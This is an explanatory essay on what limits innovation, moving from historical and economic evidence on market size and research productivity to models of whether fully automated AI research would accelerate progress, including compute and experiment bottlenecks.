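To test how demand affects innovation, researchers need markets that grow for reasons unrelated to better products. Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) used the ageing of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs used mainly by young people shrank relative to the market for drugs used in middle age. The study tracked approvals in 33 categories of drug between 1970 and 2000.

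Their theory starts with companies competing to own the best drug for a disease. Suppose the best drug earns a profit of π a year until a better one replaces it, and that better drugs arrive at a rate of n a year. With an interest rate of r, owning the best drug is worth π ÷ (r + n). If each dollar of research produces δ new drugs on average, one new drug costs 1 ÷ δ. Companies keep adding research until the value equals the cost, which gives

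new drugs per year = δ × π − r

With a profit of $100 million a year, a cost of $500 million per drug and interest at 5 per cent, companies introduce 0.15 new drugs a year, or about one every seven years. If the market and the profit double, the rate rises to 0.35, or about one every three years. Harder science makes δ smaller, which lowers the rate.

Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new drugs, excluding generic copies, and 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with a new active ingredient. Their measure of the potential market reflects only changes in population and income. Actual sales rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in line with sales. The extra drugs may have been less useful than the average one.

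Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a weaker effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.25 between a disease's potential market and the number of new drugs for it, so a market twice as large would bring only about 19 per cent more drugs.

Demand may also affect basic science less than it affects products. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) studied Medicare Part D, which extended drug insurance for older Americans, and found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade. A larger market can lead companies to develop more versions of drugs whose biology they understand, but it does not quickly produce an understanding of Alzheimer's disease.

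None of these results shows that demand set the overall pace of medicine. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, companies can always buy more research at the same price, so researchers are never scarce. But a growing market for heart drugs might attract scientists who would otherwise have worked on infections. The comparison between drug categories would then show a strong effect of demand even if total research had not changed.

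### When the problems get harder

If each improvement takes more work than the last, progress can slow even with plenty of researchers, money and customers. The best-known evidence is from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They separate growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker. The resulting number of "effective researchers" therefore includes spending on equipment as well as people. Keeping chip density doubling at its usual rate took over 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year for chips and about 5 per cent a year for crop yields.

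The economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020) reports that the number of American researchers multiplied while productivity growth fluctuated only slightly. *Ideas are getting harder to find*, a short summary of the research, reports that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Together, these figures imply that the growth rate fell by a little under half.

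The chip figures also give a rough value for φ, the exponent that measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. If research productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year, it takes about 43 years to fall 18-fold. Over that time, doubling every two years raises density about three-million-fold. These figures imply a φ of about 0.8, ignoring duplicated work. Chips therefore had a strong feedback loop, but it was still below the threshold for acceleration. If research effort had stayed at its starting level, density would have grown only about a thousandfold, doubling ten times instead of 21.

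Harder problems and a shortage of researchers could both have slowed progress in chips. The figures do not show whether people or equipment were scarcer, because the measure of "effective researchers" combines the two.

Growth and spending figures alone cannot separate harder problems from human limits. For example, two fields could each improve by 5 per cent a year with 100 researchers and later need 400 for the same rate, so that research productivity falls by three-quarters in both. In the first field, the problems have become harder, and every percentage gain needs four times as much work. In the second, the problems are no harder, but the researchers have become so specialised and duplicate so much work that 400 of them achieve what 100 used to.

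If 400 AI systems of the same basic ability replaced the 400 people in each field, and did not have to specialise and never duplicated one another's work, the second field would advance four times as fast. The first would advance no faster than before, and would need still more researchers later. Evidence on team size and how often people change fields, such as Benjamin Jones's study of inventors, can help to tell the explanations apart. It suggests that human limits caused some of the decline, but does not show how much.

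The size of the decline also depends on how effort and progress are measured. Goolsbee found that larger budgets raised scientists' pay. Where this happens, dividing spending by an average skilled wage overstates the increase in research. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of steady percentage growth as the standard. Suppose the same number of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre every year. When the yield is 50 bushels, that is 4 per cent growth, and at 150 bushels it is 1.3 per cent. By that standard, research productivity has fallen by two-thirds, although the breeders add as many bushels as before.

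The number of bushels may be the better measure for farmers, but self-sustaining acceleration depends on the percentage growth rate. Measuring in bushels instead changes what "harder" means, but it doesn't make runaway growth more likely.

### How much growth came from research

These comparisons would matter less for the wider economy if organised research had contributed little to growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that research and development produced only about 20 per cent of the growth in American output per hour since 1988, which averaged about 1.9 per cent a year. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this annual growth to private research, and Epoch adds another 0.2 for public research, based on work by Fieldhouse and Mertens. About half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings.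 Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

Epoch points out that Americans invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and that their estimated contributions to growth have about the same ratio. The comparison assumes that companies choose sensibly between capital and research and that returns to both diminish equally fast. Companies have less reason to pay for research when competitors get much of the benefit, so they may spend little on it even if its total benefits are large.

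The 20 per cent figure also counts new capital separately from research, although companies buy many machines because research has made them better or more profitable. In the standard growth model, a lasting rise in productivity leads to more investment, which raises output further. To include that extra investment, we can divide research's 0.4 points by the elasticity of output with respect to labour, which Epoch puts at about 0.6. This gives about 0.67 points, or 35 per cent of the growth in output per hour. Research's share therefore depends heavily on whether the extra investment is included, although this is a long-run rule and may not fit every period.

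Critics of the essay also objected that economic growth is a poor measure of some research, since a cure for cancer could be worth far more to people than it adds to output. Epoch accepts that fully automated research could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But it argues that automating the rest of the economy's work would add more, because employers spend about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour.

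Research may have been important to a particular technology even if Epoch's 20 per cent figure is right. Chips, for example, could not have become millions of times denser just because factories bought more of the same machines. The figure is more relevant to whether faster research alone would make the whole economy grow much faster.

### Getting ideas into use

New ideas may also fail to raise growth because few companies adopt them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, makes this case. It relies on a study by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, who followed American companies' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. They found that companies were getting at least as many ideas from each research dollar as before, and that the link between new ideas and faster company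 growth had stayed fairly stable. But the growth that all companies shared, whether or not they had new ideas, had declined.

This conflicts with Bloom and colleagues' account of where the problem is. If research still works well, more researchers would produce more ideas, but something else in the economy would still hold down growth. EIG suggests that ideas may spread more slowly from leading companies to others, a slower-growing workforce may produce fewer new firms, and large firms may use political connections to keep out competitors. Fort and co-authors do not test which of these causes is responsible.

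Its results may also be compatible with problems getting harder. Companies can obtain more patents without making larger advances, and a company can grow at its rivals' expense. If every new idea raised one firm's sales by $1 million and lowered a competitor's by the same amount, companies with ideas would keep growing faster than others, but the industry would not grow at all. A decline in the value of ideas to the economy could then appear in the trend that companies share.

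EIG's argument is stronger for productivity across the economy than for a technology such as chips. A few chip makers can keep improving their products even if most other companies are slow to use them. But slow adoption eventually affects chip makers too, because their customers pay for the next round of research.

### Which limit held where

These cases do not show that all technologies share a single limit. The table gives the most likely main limit in each case and the reason it is uncertain.

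| Setting | Most likely main limit | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| German and Austrian university science after 1933 | Leading scientists, who were hard to replace | Scientists who left kept working elsewhere |
| English textile machinery | Mechanics able to build and maintain it | Only 41 counties, and an indirect measure of skill |
| English metalworking | Cheap heat from coal, in places with long experience | Old centres may also reflect unmeasured skills |
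| Babbage's first engine | Management and the cost of skilled work | A single project |
| British cotton cloth, 1861–1865 | Raw cotton | Little doubt about production |
| Choice of which drugs to develop | Demand, within what biology allowed | Estimates of its effect differ widely |
| Chip density | Research effort, as each gain became harder | The figures combine people and equipment |

Skilled people were often scarce, but they were rarely the only limit. The strongest evidence that they differ from other inputs is how long they take to replace. Departments that lost leading scientists were still behind nearly half a century later, whereas bombed laboratories recovered within about two decades and engineers redesigned cotton machines within a few years. AI systems that do research could be copied, which would remove this delay.

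How much this would help depends on the other inputs. Suppose people and equipment are complements with an elasticity of substitution of one half, and that losing people does four times as much damage as losing the same percentage of equipment, as in Waldinger's departments. The standard formula then gives these results:

| Change | Research output | Effect of 1% more people | Effect of 1% more equipment |
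|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 times the equipment | 1.2 | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| 10 times the people | 3.6 | 0.29% | 0.71% |
| 100 times the people | 4.8 | 0.04% | 0.96% |
| 10 times both | 10 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Ten times as much equipment raises output by only about a fifth, which is roughly what we would expect from better tools if people were the bottleneck. Ten times as many people raise output more than threefold, but equipment then becomes the tighter limit. Without more equipment, adding still more people can never raise output above five times its original level. So people could have been the main limit for decades, and output could still be capped at a modest multiple once that limit is removed.

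If research effort rose fivefold and stayed there, the growth rate would at first be five times as high, but it would fall as the technology improved and the problems got harder. With φ at 0.8, as in the rough estimate for chips, growth would return to its old rate after density had risen about 3,000-fold, or between eleven and twelve doublings. With φ at −2, the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, it would return to that rate after the stock of ideas had grown by only 71 per cent.

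## When AI can do all of the research

Those figures are based on the assumption that research effort rises once and then stays at its new level. If AI systems did all of the research, effort could keep rising, because better AI software lets the same computers run more researchers. Engineers in the 1980s did not increase their own number by designing faster chips, but AI researchers who halved the computing power each of them needs would double theirs without recruiting or training anyone.

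The number of AI systems doing research could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that they could match at least millions of human researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. If one run counts as a day's work, the computers could match about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and their estimate includes computing capacity that now serves customers.

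Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this changes the equation for new ideas. Let C be the amount of computing power, and let A be the amount of research that AI software can do with each unit of it. The number of AI researchers is then C × A. Putting this in place of L in the fuller equation, δ × L^λ × A^φ, gives

new ideas per year = δ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

With computing power fixed, progress now accelerates if λ + φ is above one, whereas before φ alone had to be above one. For example, if φ is 0.5, λ must be above 0.5.

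The condition can also be written as λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1. This ratio is the return to research. In the long run, a technology's growth rate equals the return times the growth rate of research effort, so dividing the technology's past growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate of the return. If software efficiency grew by 60 per cent a year while research effort grew by 40 per cent, the return would be 1.5.

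### Good's argument and the gap in it

I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 but did not quantify it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

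Good's conclusion does not follow, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, that one designs another that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine designs a better machine, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good and add that a scarce input could also stop the loop.

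### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI systems do not yet do all of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues put the condition in a form that also covers partial automation. They multiply three elasticities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

If the product is above one, an improvement in algorithms raises AI's capabilities, and so its contribution to research, by enough to bring the next improvement sooner. This assumes that the numbers of staff and chips don't grow.

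They use a value of one for the return to research. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard fell by about two-thirds a year, so algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

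With a return of one, each doubling of efficiency must roughly double research effort. Spread over 4.5 points of capability, that doubling requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

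They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

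The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only staff, who are one input to research. Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold speed-up of staff would make AI progress 1.75 times faster, which would reduce the gain to less than 4 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is an average, and recent points were probably worth more than earlier ones. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by 3 per cent, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 15 per cent to reach the fourfold total. A company could therefore have just reached the threshold even if its average gain is below it.

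The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the choice between them can reverse the result:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

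### A bottleneck that moves within the software

AI may be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two necessary parts, whose total computing cost is the sum of the two. Suppose each part costs $50 to run, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 to $50.50. Even if AI then made that part free, it would save only another 50 cents. Progress would be fast at first, but its pace would then depend on the part that people still have to improve.

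If AI later learned to improve that part as well, a tenfold gain there would cut the total from $50.50 to $5.50. Progress could come in spurts, each ending when AI had made all the improvements it could. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. They also describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human programmers fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are only a rough guide.

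The same unevenness could let AI improve faster at AI research than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. If algorithms began to improve twice as fast, but each improvement added half as much to broad capabilities, those capabilities would grow no faster than before. AI might then make rapid progress in programming and mathematics while its usefulness in medicine or management grew at the old pace. But AI systems with only narrow capabilities might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could improve broad capabilities too.

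### More tasks and cheaper researchers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that acceleration also requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back, as in the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, a company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. The slower kind of progress sets the long-run pace, so research accelerates only if the return on that kind is above one.

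Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns were above one in 49 per cent of simulations, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. The 1.07 is based on estimates of efficiency growth that range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

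The capability estimate may be too high. It relies on the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. At that rate, AI would take over about two-thirds of the remaining work in five months. But Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, so the remainder fell by only about a quarter. Putting this slower rate into Tadepalli's formula reduces the return on capability to about one. This is only five months of data from one company, but it suggests that the limit could as easily be capability as efficiency.

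Tadepalli's results are compatible with the shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues found, because a loop could be too weak today and become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's current help is enough, while Tadepalli asked where recent trends would eventually lead.

### How fast progress might become after full automation

For the case where AI does all of the research, Chan and colleagues take the return to research in three areas of AI from Ho and Whitfill. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above one, so progress would accelerate in each area. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide, and two extend well below one.

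They then calculate how soon AI progress could become ten times as fast as today. They use the average λ of 1.40 and the matching average of 1.01 for 1 − φ. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is by then more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

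The result depends heavily on the λ of 1.40, which makes no allowance for duplicated work. The table shows the same calculation with a λ of 0.5.

| Return to research | λ | Time for each doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% of the previous one | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 91% of the previous one | 44 months |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 109% of the previous one | Never |

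With the same return and a λ of 0.5, progress still accelerates, but it takes 24 doublings to become ten times as fast. Software would have to become about 16 million times better, and it might reach a physical limit first. However, all of these times start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones.

Chan and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the estimates. The data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some algorithmic improvements help only very large models, so the return could be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements after a model's main training. The studies measured how efficiently developers can train models, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the models run. The calculation also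 assumes no shortage of computing power or data.

Another limit is the time it takes to build each new system. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. To sustain that pace, developers would have to improve existing models between training runs or make the runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but do not know how far either could go.

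Ord shows that a minimum time per round rules out infinite progress by a fixed date, however large the gains become, but does not rule out acceleration. If each round takes three months and four successive rounds multiply performance by 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI is 1,024 times better after a year. In Yudkowsky's example of chip engineers who run on their own chips, progress became infinite within three years only because each round took half as long as the one before. Burtsev finds a similar limit for loops in general. If each development cycle can turn a small improvement into one 1.5 times as large, more research cannot make it grow faster than that unless the cycles become shorter.

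### Loops through hardware and the economy

AI could also help design better chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines these loops in one model. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better chips speed up software research and better software speeds up chip research. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

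Davidson and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that AI would have to automate only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector to reach that point, and that automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. A task in chip research counts for about ten times as much as a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns in hardware have diminished more slowly than elsewhere. The earlier figures for Moore's law fit this, since chip density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it.

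In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Close to the 13 per cent threshold, this could take many decades.

These results depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which means human tasks never become a bottleneck, because a given percentage increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage. Past automation gives some reason to doubt this assumption. By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate, machines took over far more than 13 per cent of the work in American private business after 1950, and growth did not explode. Those machines did little research, so the comparison is imperfect. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

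Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough judgements of the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because companies can install new software at once but need years to build a chip factory.

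Improvements can also pass between companies. In Burtsev's model, a company's own loop might return only 70 per cent of each improvement, so the effect would fade. If a rival's use of the same improvement returned another 40 per cent, and the same were true in the other direction, the total would be 110 per cent and progress would accelerate.

### The slow-company thought experiment

Another way to estimate the effect of AI researchers is to imagine how much progress would suffer if human researchers were slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum essay, compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power:

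| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800, all of median ability | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, all among the world's best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Advanced AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

In the automated company, AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people, so they get fifty years of working time in one calendar year. The essay estimates that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves in its week. If moving from the slow company to the ordinary one makes progress ten times faster, moving from the ordinary company to the automated one should help at least as much, and the essay's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects little gain from automation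 would have to explain why slowing researchers down affects progress so much more than speeding them up.

Complementary inputs can explain it. Suppose that research depends equally on human thought and computing power, and that only the speed of thought changes. The standard formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers 50 times slower | Researchers 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
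| 0.5 | Progress 25 times slower | Progress 2 times faster |
| 1 | Progress 7 times slower | Progress 7 times faster |
| 2 | Progress 3 times slower | Progress 16 times faster |

The loss from slower researchers equals the gain from faster ones only if the elasticity is one. With an elasticity of 0.5, slowing researchers down would be disastrous, but speeding them up would only double the pace. We therefore cannot use the thought experiment to infer how much speeding researchers up would help without a separate estimate of the elasticity.

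The essay considers this objection, using the example of a wheat farm where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. It replies that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and has remained useful throughout, so today's balance between people and chips is unlikely to be special. It also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and could doubt the value of faster researchers for the same reasons. They would be wrong if human companies make much more progress than theirs.

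One commenter replied that companies have adapted to their current balance of researchers and chips. The slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no methods for using so many. If researchers had always been that slow, companies would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs to finish in a day. They would still make less progress than real companies, but the gap would be smaller than it seems when we imagine today's companies suddenly slowing down.

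Another commenter questioned whether computing power had become more plentiful. Researchers often have to test an idea on a model close in size to the largest ones, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. As the largest models grew, a useful test required more computing power. A ten-million-fold increase in computing power may therefore have allowed few additional tests of that kind. If so, the increase is weak evidence that faster researchers could run enough experiments.

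## Compute, experiments and data as the next limit

AI researchers need experiments because they can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will improve it. A researcher may have a good argument for a new way of ordering the training data, but usually has to train one model with the change and one without to find out whether it works. If AI systems took over the reasoning, they would still need chips to run these tests.

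AI companies divide their computing power, or compute, among several uses. They run many experiments before the final training run, which produces the model they release. They now also use compute to run AI systems that help with research. Much of the rest goes to serving customers.

### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of it went on the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The remaining 90 per cent paid for experiments, basic research, computer-generated training data and other development work. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year.

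Two smaller Chinese companies published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
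| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The figures also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between runs or after a failed job.

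More recent figures are much larger but less detailed. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, according to Epoch AI. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's total compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The cost of running AI researchers is the least known. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). OpenAI did not give the share itself, but growth of that size means it cannot have started above 1 per cent.

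AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will eventually use 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. On those figures, even if the AI researchers needed no compute to run, moving the freed compute to experiments would raise the experiments' share to at most 45 per cent, an increase of less than a third.

### Two estimates from the same data

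How much limited compute would slow research depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Some forecasters, replying to arguments based on Amdahl's law, have said it can, which would make thought and compute substitutes. They would be complements if every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure which is true in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how four companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their first model gives the equation

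ln(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies use about σ per cent more of it per researcher. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

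Their second model adds one assumption, that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. What counts is then the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute for a frontier training run

The multiplier x accounts for learning from smaller tests. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run is good enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

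The same purchases can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by using 400 times as much compute per researcher. Its spending has shifted heavily towards compute, and σ is about 2.6. Now suppose that frontier training runs grew 1,000-fold over the same years and experiments had to grow with them. Each experiment then costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs 0.4 times as many per researcher. That is a modest cut for such a large price increase, which suggests that the company could not easily replace experiments, and σ is about 0.2.

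Whitfill and Wu also worked out what would happen in each case if AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. In the table, λ and φ are the exponents introduced earlier for the number of researchers and the stock of ideas, and c is the weight of compute in research. The last column uses λ = 0.8, φ = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway software progress | Example |
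|---|---|---|
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3: met |
| Exactly one | φ + (1 − c) × λ > 1 | 0.9: not met |
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.5: not met |

If the elasticity is below one, millions of AI researchers raise research effort only up to a ceiling set by the experiments. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if φ were above one, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause it. Whitfill and Wu find a φ that high fairly implausible.

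According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Under the second model, this growth helps research only if companies do not use all the added compute for bigger models. If a company's research compute and the size of its final training runs both grow 2.5-fold, it can run no more frontier-size experiments than before.

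### How far to trust the estimates

One result favours the second model. Accounting for the size of training runs drastically changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the first model were complete.

But the second model relies more on the weakest data. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter as long as it stays constant, so Epoch AI's much higher estimate of spending on experiments does not by itself undermine the result. However, a constant fraction also fixes the number of frontier-size experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship the model is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

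The fraction can change. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

Both results held up in Whitfill and Wu's basic checks, but they depend on the assumption that all researchers are equally able. An AI system that was better at choosing experiments might need fewer of them. I would not use either number as a forecast.

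### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be for a company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but expect it to be expensive. AI agents could replace the staff in this experiment at lower cost. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

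Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change for such a survey to ask about. If researchers and compute are equally important, the standard formula implies that doubling researchers would raise research effort by 33 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Few managers could reliably tell those apart. Ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by 1.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, so a question about a tenfold change would be more informative, though harder to answer from experience.

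Companies could also publish how the size of their experiments has changed as their final AI models grew. This would test the assumption on which the two models differ.

### What small experiments can reveal

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect either answer. Researchers can already train a series of small models, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to predict how a much larger model will do. Further research might improve these predictions. But a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

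Small experiments could remove the limit only if researchers kept getting better at learning from them. In the second model, a fixed x of 1,000 allows a thousand times as many useful tests as an x of 1, but it does not change the condition for runaway progress. More efficient algorithms do not help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion.

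Some advances appear to depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the main stage of training had become about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier models. Over five years, those rates compound to about an 8-fold gain for small models and a 98-fold gain for frontier models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when developers use a lot of training compute and fairly small ones when they use little.

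This matters because forecasts usually assume that a better algorithm multiplies the value of any amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms after that, but capability wouldn't increase further until the company got more compute.

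Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on larger models and had little reason to look for ideas that made the best use of a fixed number of chips. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might concentrate on small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

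I find this plausible, and the 1.5-fold yearly gain for small models shows that some progress is possible at that scale, but it is slow. If algorithms improved only at that rate while research effort kept tripling each year, the return to research would be about 0.37, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use a value of one in their main calculation. Developers would have to find improvements for small models much faster than they have so far.

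### Training runs that take months

More chips would not remove every delay. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run took between 90 and 165 days. If an idea can only be tested near that model's scale, researchers may have to wait months for a result, however quickly they think.

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving a model between long training runs by training it further on particular skills or giving it better software for using tools.

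Shortening training runs would require more efficient training. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut language-model training time by 1 per cent, which would save about a day on a 90-day run. Much larger savings would require many such improvements or new methods.

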